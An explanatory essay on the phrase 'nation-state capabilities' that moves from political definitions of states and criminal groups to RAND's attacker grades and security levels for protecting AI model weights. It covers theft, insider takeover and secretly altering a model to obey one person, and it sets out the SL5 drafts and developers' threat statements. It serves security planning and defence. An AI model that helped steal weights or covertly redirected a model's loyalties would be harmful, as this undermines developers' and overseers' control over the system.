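# What "nation-state capabilities" means in debates about who could control advanced AI

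## States, governments, firms and criminal organisations

The phrase "nation-state capabilities" comes from computer security, where it describes an attacker with the staff, money, tools and patience of a national intelligence agency, such as the American NSA or the Russian GRU. Writers on artificial intelligence use it mostly for adversaries that could steal an advanced AI system from the company that made it, and sometimes for the power such a system might give whoever controls it.

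The phrase "nation-state capabilities" covers both what an actor is and what it can do. An actor may be a state, a ministry, a company or a gang, with whatever authority the law gives it. What it can do depends on its people, money, access and time. Status and capability often go together, since many of the most skilled and patient hackers work for governments. When they don't, arguments about who could build, steal or seize a powerful AI system become muddled. Political scientists, lawyers and security firms also use the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

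### Nation, state and government

A nation is a group of people who think of themselves as one people, usually because they share a language, history, culture or ancestry. Scholars have never agreed on a stricter definition. Some nations, such as the Kurds and the Roma, have no state of their own. A state is a political organisation that governs a population in a territory and claims the sole right to authorise force there. A government is the people and offices that run a state at a given time. When the Labour Party took office in Britain in July 2024, the government changed, but the British state kept the same treaties, debts and nuclear submarines.

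The usual legal test for a state comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only countries in the Americas have ratified the treaty, but lawyers elsewhere start from the same four criteria. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition, so it may make laws, run courts and defend itself before any other government has acknowledged it. In practice, statehood can be less clear-cut. Somaliland has governed its own population and territory since 1991, but most governments still treat it as part of Somalia.

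The German sociologist Max Weber thought that no list of purposes could define the state, so in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) he defined it by the means peculiar to it, physical force. People who live together in a territory form a state if they successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" there. "Successfully" makes statehood partly a matter of fact and degree, so a government that has lost half its territory to rebels is less of a state in Weber's sense, even if it keeps its seat at the United Nations. "Legitimate" means only that people consider the force legitimate. Under this monopoly, others such as bodyguards and private prison officers can still use force to the extent that the state permits.

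Weber also argued that to keep such a monopoly, rulers need a staff that obeys and control of the material resources needed to use force. In a modern state the staff do not own those resources, much as factory workers do not own the factory. Weber distinguished political officials, whom a leader can dismiss at will, from administrative officials, who carry out their superiors' orders even when they think the orders are wrong. This arrangement allows one government to replace another without breaking the state, but it also means that whoever captures the top offices gains control of the whole apparatus.

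### How "nation state" came to mean hackers

Security analysts use "nation-state actor" to mean a state, or people who work for one, whatever the ethnic or cultural make-up of its population. Strictly, a nation state is a state whose population largely shares one national identity, as those of Japan and Iceland nearly do. The United Kingdom fits this definition badly, because it contains English, Scottish and Welsh people who regard themselves as separate nations, and people in Northern Ireland are divided over whether they are British or Irish. Analysts would still class GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as a nation-state actor.

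This looser sense is older than computer security, since English speakers have long used "nation-state" as a formal word for a sovereign country. No single document seems to have first applied it to hackers, but that use probably grew out of events in the 2000s and early 2010s. In the 2000s defenders met intruders who, unlike ordinary thieves, stayed inside networks for months or years and preferred designs and correspondence to credit card numbers. American military staff and contractors called them "advanced persistent threats", which did not specify whom they worked for. Companies then became more willing to attribute intrusions to governments. Google disclosed in January 2010 an intrusion that it traced to China, and in 2012 it began to warn account holders about suspected "state-sponsored attackers". In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly tied one hacking group to Unit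 61398 of the Chinese army, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

Writers in those years used terms loosely. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used "nation", "state" and "national government" almost interchangeably. As security firms sorted attackers into types such as criminals, activists and nation states, "nation state" came to mean the hackers as well as the government that employed them. "Nation-state capabilities" broadened the meaning further, because people could now apply it to anyone as skilled as those hackers, whoever paid them.

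### Firms and criminal groups

A firm, in the sense that matters for AI, is a legal person, which means that a state's law lets it own property, sign contracts, borrow and go to court in its own name, separately from its shareholders. Founders create a firm by registering it with a state, which decides what the firm must disclose, what duties its directors owe and when a court may wind it up. A firm can outlive its founders and earn more than many countries produce. It has no citizens and no independent right to use force. Chartered companies that once kept armies, such as the English East India Company, were granted that power by a crown.

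No register lists criminal organisations, and governments struggled to define them. The agreed definition comes from the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000). Under Article 2, an organised criminal group is a structured group of three or more persons that exists for a period of time and acts in concert to commit one or more serious crimes for financial or other material benefit. A crime counts as serious if the maximum penalty is at least four years in prison. UNODC's *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018), a teaching text from the UN's drugs and crime office, explains that a structured group needs no formal hierarchy or continuous membership. The negotiators had considered how quickly such groups change their business and, according to another part of the same course, chose to define the actors and leave the list of crimes open.

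Three people who run a ransomware scheme from a flat therefore fall under the same definition as a mafia with thousands of members. The definition depends mainly on a group's purpose, and not on its skill, weapons or wealth. The negotiators read "material benefit" broadly, to include rings that trade in child abuse material for sexual motives. A group that kills for a political or religious cause falls outside the definition unless it also commits crimes for gain.

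### The Islamic State as a border case

The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and proclaimed a caliphate there, combined features of several of these categories. No government recognised it and it lived partly from crime, but it also governed. *Good Rebel Governance*, a book on the Syrian war, describes the group's rule in the city of Raqqa between 2014 and 2016, where it quickly established a monopoly over coercion, raised money from natural resources, looting and taxes, and provided a wide range of services. Revkin's *Does the Islamic State Have a "Social Contract"?* uses the group's own documents to reconstruct the bargain it claimed to offer its "citizens", and finds that it enforced this bargain mainly through its courts. Civilians who thought those institutions were more legitimate tended to cooperate more.

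By Weber's test, ISIS came close to being a state while its rule lasted. Its status is less certain under the Montevideo criteria. It had a population, a government and territory, though the front lines moved and it claimed far more than it held. It was weakest on the capacity for relations with other states, since none would open any. Article 11 of the convention also binds its parties not to recognise territory taken by force. The Middle East Policy Council's *The Significance of ISIS’s State Building in Syria* leaves the legal question aside and examines the political functions that the group performed, such as stabilisation and the extraction of resources. That is a sensible choice for anyone who wants to know what such an organisation can do.

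Researchers disagree about how much of this was government and how much was robbery. Middle East Forum's *Unseen Islamic State Financial Accounts for Deir az-Zor Province* reproduces the finance office's own books for an oil-rich province of eastern Syria, covering 23 December 2014 to 22 January 2015. The province brought in more than eight million dollars that month, and VICE News concluded from the entries that the group paid its fighters more by stealing from its subjects than by taxing them. Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation* finds that when oil revenue fell from the autumn of 2014, the group added new taxes in the oil-producing districts and did not increase looting. Both findings could be right, because one month of accounts can show how much money came from seizures but not whether that amount was rising or falling. A ledger also does not distinguish court-imposed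 fines from theft. Whether a seizure, such as that of a refugee's house, counts as theft depends on whether one accepts that the group could make law.

The group's later record looks worse. According to the European Institute of Peace, its economic effect was mainly extractive. It stopped providing local services and spent its oil and tax money on the war once the American-led coalition and its Syrian allies advanced. Taxation alone would not have made the group a state, since *Beyond Greed*, a study of how armed groups raise money, cites a dataset of rebel institutions in which taxing civilians is the most common act of governance.

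Iraq overran Kuwait in August 1990, and the Kuwaiti government fled to Saudi Arabia with no territory and almost no power. The United Nations still recognised it as the government of Kuwait, and a coalition of states fought to restore it. The Islamic State, by contrast, had no legal status that could outlast the loss of its territory.

### States as protection rackets

The Islamic State's likeness to a government fits an argument made by the American sociologist Charles Tilly. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares the rulers of early modern Europe with racketeers. A racketeer creates a threat and then charges people to reduce it, and rulers who stirred up wars and then taxed their subjects for protection did something similar on a larger scale. State and criminal violence overlapped for a long time. Kings commissioned privateers, lords sheltered bandits, and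 discharged soldiers went on looting without royal permission. The distinction became clear only as rulers disarmed their rivals. The Tudors broke up the private armies of English lords, and from the 1620s Louis XIII of France, on the advice of his minister Richelieu, pulled down the castles of rebel nobles.

Tilly took his way of accounting for protection from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds, and collects 75 million in tax. The remaining 25 million is tribute, the profit of the racket. If a merchant pays the prince 10 pounds for access to markets, and foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access, the merchant gains 5 pounds of what Lane called protection rent. He therefore has a reason to want the prince to succeed. War was expensive, so rulers built tax offices and courts and borrowed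 from bankers. When Louis XIV died in 1715, the French crown owed about eighteen times its annual revenue.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained why a bandit would govern. He began with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but whom people preferred to a roving bandit known as White Wolf. A roving bandit takes everything he can, so his victims stop producing what the next bandit would take. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out collects more by taking a regular share, because his subjects then have a reason to work and invest. He will also pay for public goods, as long as he gets his money back through taxes. If he taxes a share *t* of all income, he recovers an extra dollar of spending only if it raises total income by at least 1/*t* dollars, which is three dollars when *t* is one third.

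The ruler's expected time in power matters as much as his share. He gains more by confiscating an asset than by taxing it if he expects to lose power before the tax adds up to the asset's value. Ignoring interest, a farm worth 100 that yields 5 a year in tax takes twenty years to reach that point. A ruler who expects to last ten years therefore gains more by seizing the farm, while one who expects to last thirty gains more by taxing it.

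Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and Olson reasoned mostly from logic and familiar history. Firmer evidence has since come from eastern Congo. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) studied how armed groups responded when demand for minerals rose. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide, so when demand for it jumped, the groups set up illicit customs posts at the mines and offered protection there. Gold is easy to hide, so after a similar jump in demand, they instead set up taxes and administrations in the villages where people spent the proceeds. Villagers were better off with a stationary bandit than without one. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a military operation made it impossible for rebels to collect taxes, the rebels turned to plundering the people they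 had previously taxed.

Together these works make a good case that organised violence can produce taxes, order and administration without anyone's consent or recognition, and that armed rulers loot more when they expect to lose power soon. They do not support the further claim that today's states are simply rackets. Tilly confined his claim to a few centuries of European history and stressed that subjects who resisted won rights, courts and assemblies that limited their rulers' power. Olson argued that a democratic majority taxes less than an autocrat would, because the majority also earns its living in the economy it taxes.

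They also do not suggest that a gang with enough guns automatically becomes a state. Some of the stationary bandits in the Congo study were soldiers in the army of a recognised state, but the militias that ran the same racket gained no recognition by doing so. *On the origins of the state* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017), an earlier summary of the research, noted that functions such as welfare came much later in the history of states. Gangs also lack legitimacy, which Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, defined as the probability that other authorities will confirm a given authority's decisions. For example, border guards abroad accept a French passport, but nobody accepted papers from the Islamic State.

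### The powers that usually come with statehood

Seven powers bear on the control of AI.

- States tax. They can pay for projects that earn nothing, and they can borrow against taxes that they have yet to collect. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, on figures that Tilly cites.
- They make law, including the law under which AI companies exist and trade.
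- They can compel people and firms to testify, serve in the army, surrender goods or hand over data. Under Article 9 of the Montevideo Convention a state's jurisdiction covers all the inhabitants of its territory, foreigners included.
- They maintain armies and police forces.
- They run intelligence services, whose officers break the laws of other countries with their own government's approval.
- They shield their agents from arrest. Diplomats enjoy immunity by treaty. Hackers do not, but a hacker who stays at home is safe if the government there refuses to extradite him, and the five Chinese officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 have never faced trial in the United States.
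- They can wait. A state can fund an operation or a laboratory for decades, through several changes of government.

Every state holds these powers in law, but very few are strong in all of them in practice. Nine states have nuclear weapons, Costa Rica has had no army since the late 1940s, and Tuvalu, a member of the United Nations, has about ten thousand inhabitants. The largest technology firms take in more money each year than most governments do, and some small firms sell skills that many states lack. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, built a business on selling phone-hacking software to governments that could not have written it. The founder who controls a profitable company may also plan for the next twenty years, while Olson's insecure autocrat has every reason to think only about next year.

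### Model weights and five routes to control

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly, often over months and on thousands of specialised chips, until the model performs well. This is expensive, but the finished weights are cheap to copy, since even a large model fits on a few hard drives. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge, and can remove its safeguards with some further training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them secret and sell access over the internet. This is common for frontier models, which are at least as capable as the best models existing when they are developed.

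An actor who wants control of such a model has five ways to get it.

- Build it. This takes chips, electricity, data, rare expertise and billions of dollars. Large firms do it now, a rich state could, and no known criminal group comes near.
- Steal it, by hacking into the developer's computers, bribing an employee or placing an agent among the staff. Theft needs skill and patience more than wealth, although the thief still needs computers on which to run the copy.
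- Use it as a customer. A payment card may be enough, sometimes under a false name. Control is partial, because the developer can watch what customers do and cut them off. Some customers collect a model's answers to train a model of their own, a practice known as distillation.
- Compel its developer, through a court order, a new law, emergency powers or nationalisation.
- Take it over from inside. An executive, an engineer or an official who already has access can turn the system to private ends, or can alter it so that it obeys one person in secret.

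Lawful compulsion is the only one of these that needs the authority of a state. A gang can threaten a company's staff, but it cannot make a court enforce its demands. A government can compel an AI developer only if the developer has offices, staff or assets within its reach, so most states have little chance of obtaining a frontier model this way. They have to buy access or steal a copy, as a private actor would.

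### Who answers for an attack

Many arrangements fall between an intelligence officer stealing model weights under orders and a criminal stealing them for money. Healey's 2012 brief covered these cases. He criticised "attribution fixation", the belief that nobody can name the organisation or country behind an attack until technicians have identified the attacking machines. Healey argued that, for policymakers, knowing who is to blame can matter more than knowing who carried out the attack. He proposed holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or their citizens, and graded that responsibility in ten steps.

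| Healey's term | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop an attack by private hackers |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but cannot stop the attack |
| State-ignored | Knows of the attack and takes no official action |
| State-encouraged | Encourages private hackers, who run the attack themselves |
| State-shaped | Gives the private hackers some support |
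| State-coordinated | Coordinates them, for instance by suggesting targets or timing |
| State-ordered | Directs private hackers to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private hackers together |

TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a security blog post published nine months after the chart, praised it and remarked that nobody seemed to be using its terms. The chart has since found some users. For instance, the think tank interface defines "state-backed" cyber operations as anything from state-encouraged to state-integrated. A practical weakness of the scale is that neighbouring steps can look identical from outside. For example, a foreign prosecutor may receive the same reply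 from a government that cannot stop a gang as from one that is unwilling to.

International law attributes a narrower range of cyber operations to states. In a 2020 statement collected by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Australia said that an operation legally belongs to a state if, for example, it was carried out by a state organ, by people exercising governmental authority, or by private actors under the state's direction or control. These criteria plainly cover the steps from state-ordered to state-integrated, with some argument over rogue units. They probably exclude encouragement and even a good deal of support. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it declined to attribute the rebels' own acts to the United States on that ground alone. A criminal group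 can therefore receive money and shelter from a government without its operations legally becoming the state's.

### Status and capability

An actor's status is its legal standing and the authority that comes with it, while its capability is what it can actually do. Article 4 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* separates the two for states by basing a state's rights on its existence as a person under international law, not on its power to secure them. Tuvalu and the United States therefore have equal legal status, although they are unequal in every other respect that matters to an AI developer.

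The term "nation-state capabilities" describes how capable an actor is, but it takes its name from a political status, that of being a state. RAND, an American research institute, partly avoids this confusion by grading attackers on what they can carry out, regardless of who employs them. The distinction matters in practice to a company that holds valuable model weights. To guard against theft, the company has to estimate its attackers' skill, budget and patience, and a team of former intelligence officers working privately may be as dangerous as the agency they left. If the company receives a government order, it has to answer however good its encryption is, and it needs to know which office issued the order and under what law.

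## RAND's scale of attackers and the security of AI models

A company that wants to protect its model weights from "nation-state" attackers has to decide how many people and how much money and time to assume those attackers have. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on the theft, copying or mimicry of frontier models, gives figures for all three. It focuses on the weights because a thief who has them avoids most of the developer's expense. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

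### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations in five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should be able to stop operations in that category. Because RAND grades operations, one organisation can appear in several categories. For example, a capable hacker group that attacks targets at random belongs in OC2, and the routine work of a great power's spies ranks below the few operations their government cares about most.

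| Grade and RAND's title | People and time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
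| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider already has access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
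| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, and the same state resources | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations |

From OC2 upwards, the headcount rises tenfold at each step, and the budget rises by a factor of ten or a hundred. RAND says only that operations in a grade are roughly comparable to these descriptions or weaker, so the numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. Each grade also includes the abilities of every grade below it.

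OC3 is the most varied of RAND's five attacker categories, covering famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no hacking skill or budget, but can already open files that a criminal syndicate would spend months trying to reach. RAND grouped them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company that claims protection against OC3 ought to say whether it means outsiders, insiders or both.

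RAND's scale measures capability but counts some of a state's authority as part of it. The titles of OC4 and OC5 refer to "cyber-capable institutions" rather than states, so a private organisation could qualify by title alone, and several technology firms could afford a billion-dollar operation. But the definitions under the titles include legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which private organisations normally lack, and RAND's examples are intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation states. An attacker with a thousand experts, a billion dollars and no government behind it therefore has no obvious place on the scale. For such cases, RAND advises picking the grade that fits best and adjusting the defences.

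Not every state is at the top of the scale either. North Korea allegedly invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, according to RAND, which puts this at 10 to 20 per cent of the country's military budget. If that is a yearly sum, one OC5 operation costing the full $1 billion over three years would take up roughly 40 to 80 per cent of it. RAND thinks the most capable countries can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, which at OC4's upper limits would require 10,000 people and $1 billion annually. The American defence department alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

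### How experts scored the attacks

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people to find out what attackers at each grade could do. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and two studied insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine classes. Four classes cover ordinary computer intrusion, such as running unauthorised code or misusing somebody's login. The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and similar access to data, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

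RAND included an attack on the list if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret.

The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each grade. A score represents the chance that a single operation by the most able attacker in the grade succeeds against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker is still far from taking them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to begin with the estimates they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore a summary of opinion that RAND's researchers settled on after several rounds and some workshops, rather than averages of 32 independent answers.

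A low score for one operation can still mean a high risk for the company, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if *p* were 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 88 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a defender who notices one will usually close the gap it used, but a country that can mount a hundred serious operations a year can keep trying after many failures.

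Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1, meaning likely infeasible, for every attacker up to and including OC3, but scored higher for OC4 or OC5. These eight are the closest RAND's work comes to a list of "nation-state capabilities" in the strict sense, things that intelligence agencies can probably do and criminal syndicates probably can't. A company whose security experience comes from fighting criminals may never have prepared for them. The other 30 attacks don't separate the two groups this way, and many are familiar to any security team. Intelligence agencies can use those too, and RAND notes that more investment against one class of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

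The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary computer intrusion than about physical entry, human intelligence and attacks through suppliers, where fewer academics work and fewer attackers operate. This makes it harder to use the scale to define nation-state capability, because the evidence is thinnest for the grades that the phrase refers to. Several of RAND's national security interviewees said that the public never hears of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about. If so, a count of known attacks would understate what states can do. Outsiders also have to take part of the case on trust, from people whose job is to guard against such attacks.

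### Known leaks of model weights

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy online about a week after the announcement. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer who had early access. Both developers had already shared the weights outside the company, so neither leak required a spy agency.

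These two leaks became known because someone published the weights. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. A year without a confirmed theft, especially a recent year, would therefore be weak evidence that no theft occurred, but it would not be evidence of a secret theft either.

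### Why the price of an attack misleads

Security specialists often judge a defence by what it would cost to break. RAND's example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over the Chrome browser, which is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A company could conclude from this that it is safe from anyone who would gain less, but only if the attacker has to start from nothing. An intelligence service that has already built its tools pays only the marginal cost of using them again.

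If a set of tools costs *F* to develop and is shared by *n* operations, each of which costs a further *m* to run, the average cost of an operation is *F*/*n* + *m*. The figures below are invented. They are for a hypothetical spy agency and criminal group that need the same tools and differ only in how often they would use them.

| Invented figures | Spy agency | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Development of the tools (*F*) | $20 million | $20 million |
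| Operations that share them (*n*) | 100 | 4 |
| Development cost per operation (*F*/*n*) | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Marginal cost of an operation (*m*) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Average cost of an operation | $350,000 | $5.15 million |

The criminal group will build the tools only if it expects to make more than $5.15 million, on average, from each of its four operations. The agency's average cost is $350,000 per operation, but it has already spent the $20 million on tools, so it will attack the next target if it thinks the weights are worth more than $150,000. A developer that put the cost of a break-in at $20.15 million would overestimate the agency's cost for that target by a factor of about 134.

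The gap narrows when the agency counts the risk that a defender will discover a tool it uses. RAND mentions this risk for flaws that an attacker could have reused elsewhere. If the operation has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a tool that would cost $10 million to replace, the expected loss is $500,000, which raises the agency's true marginal cost to $650,000. That is more than four times the original figure, but still only about a thirtieth of what a newcomer would pay. The risk of discovery also suggests why an agency might save its best tools for the targets it values most, which may well include frontier weights.

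Criminals try to avoid the fixed cost. Between 2015 and 2018, the gang behind the SamSam ransomware attacked unpatched computers through flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012. It had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. Other criminals buy tools from specialists, who spread the cost of development over many customers, as an agency spreads it over many operations. A spy agency therefore has the greatest advantage where no such market exists.

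The same distinction applies to RAND's table, where the budgets cover the operation itself but not the infrastructure. Two attackers who each spend $1 million on an operation may be in different grades if one has spent twenty years gaining access to telephone networks and the other has only recently started.

### What it takes to stop them

RAND's benchmark for each security level lists the measures that experts thought a company would need at a minimum. SL1 is ordinary good practice with commercial products. SL2 applies such practice thoroughly and keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, but does not account for insiders. At SL3, the company reduces the number of people with access to the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and runs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and, at critical points, protection built into hardware rather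 than software alone. SL5 requires eight layers. Except for copies in use, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, under protection equivalent to what the American government requires for its most sensitive secrets.

The size of a frontier model makes it slower to steal. RAND put the weights of such models in the terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave a machine delays a thief. Copying a two-terabyte model through a single exit takes about 23 days at one megabyte a second and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. But answers to users have to pass through the same exit, and ten kilobytes a second is only about 1,700 words a second, which is enough for a small team but far too little for a public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they would do little harm to legitimate use, while others thought them both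 ineffective and crippling.

The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. One view was that the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, and another was that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND took a position between them, saying in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Even SL5, as RAND defines it, requires only a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most OC5 operations.

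Engineers have since begun to turn SL5 into a specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force, dated March and released more widely in May. It opens by describing an attacker with about 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. These figures restate RAND's description of an OC5 attacker and are not an estimate of what the defence would cost. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It is therefore starting with work that takes years, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

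Thiergart and colleagues describe a developer whose AI systems do most of its research. It would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it could accept isolation that a public service could not. Its network would have no outside connections, and the weights would sit in enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Each enclave would have a deliberately narrow exit, and any transfer too large for it would travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this design may rule out training one model across several distant sites. Commercial AI chips are another obstacle, since their makers do not design them to withstand an attacker with physical access.

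RAND has become more optimistic, at least about a narrower problem. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026), published in August, presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and claims that they can be built now with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitions, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This does not really contradict RAND's 2024 verdict, because its doubts then concerned systems connected to the internet, and a data centre is easier to defend if its developer gives up most of its customers. The claim has also not yet been tested, since the report recommends that detailed design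 and prototyping should start.

### Stealing the know-how instead

Protecting a model's weights does not protect the methods used to develop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival that steals a good method can use it in every model it builds afterward, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that will become outdated.

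Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with twenty experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how. Many of the differences between weights and know-how follow from size, since two terabytes of weights take time to move, while a researcher can explain a new training technique over dinner. The experts were most worried about people, including employees who reveal information by accident, and they judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs because these rely on the defender's carelessness. The paper's highest level of protection includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the more elaborate physical measures were worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential.

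Know-how is easier to steal than weights but harder to use. A gang that stole a training method would need the chips, data and engineers to train a frontier model, not just the computers to run one, so it would probably have to sell the method to a state or a large firm. Weak attackers can therefore steal methods, but the theft mainly benefits strong ones. RAND's 2024 list also includes distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

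### When the weights are public

None of these defences applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. These developers instead have to judge in advance who might misuse a model and how much it would help them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes describing such people by six attributes instead of a single grade: technical sophistication with AI, knowledge of the harmful field (such as virology), organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the others has five, which allows 12,500 profiles.

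A profile of an attacker's separate strengths is more useful than a single scale when the attacker is strong in some ways and weak in others. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money and poor facilities but deep knowledge and plenty of time. The cell's grade on RAND's scale would depend on whether it was judged by its budget or its patience. To find out whether a model would help this cell, a developer can test it with people who have the same mix of skills. Zhang thinks developers should write down such a profile before they run a test, as medical researchers register a trial before they see the results. Otherwise, two laboratories may imagine different attackers but believe they have measured the same risk.

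Zhang's profiles leave out identity and affiliation, so they separate capability from status more cleanly than RAND does. They are less useful for telling one spy agency's operation from another's. The top tiers begin at 100 people, six months and $10 million, so an ordinary OC4 operation and an OC5 operation costing a hundred times as much fall in the same tier for both people and time, and at most one tier apart for money. This loses little for open weights, because downloading them doesn't require a large budget. Unlike RAND's grades, the profiles don't come with matching levels of protection. The taxonomy is also a proposal built from existing literature, and its value will depend on whether it improves developers' tests.

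### What developers say about their attackers

Twelve frontier developers had published safety policies by 21 April 2026, and Zhang collected what each said about who might misuse its models. The table shows the range across six of the larger companies. Its middle column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer and date of policy | Attackers named for weapons | Attackers named for cyberattacks |
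|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | A person who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level understanding |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, expert-backed teams with moderate or larger resources | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
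| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells of low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources | None directly; the policy refers to tasks that take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From people with a general scientific education to experts with doctorates | From low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices, experts, non-state actors and terrorists | Professional hackers and people acting alone |

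These statements describe which users a developer fears, not which attackers it promises to keep away from its weights. In Zhang's table, only Google DeepMind connects the two in RAND's terms. It argues in its policy that the people a model would help most with such weapons, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3. This is reasonable if thieves keep the models they steal, since amateurs who want such weapons are seldom skilled at theft. But a criminal syndicate or a state could publish or sell a stolen model, and anyone could download LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

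A policy that names an attacker may still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores cover risk management as a whole, with security against theft as only one part, and they measure what companies have written down, which may be less than what they do. The paper also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, which would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had broken a promise. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

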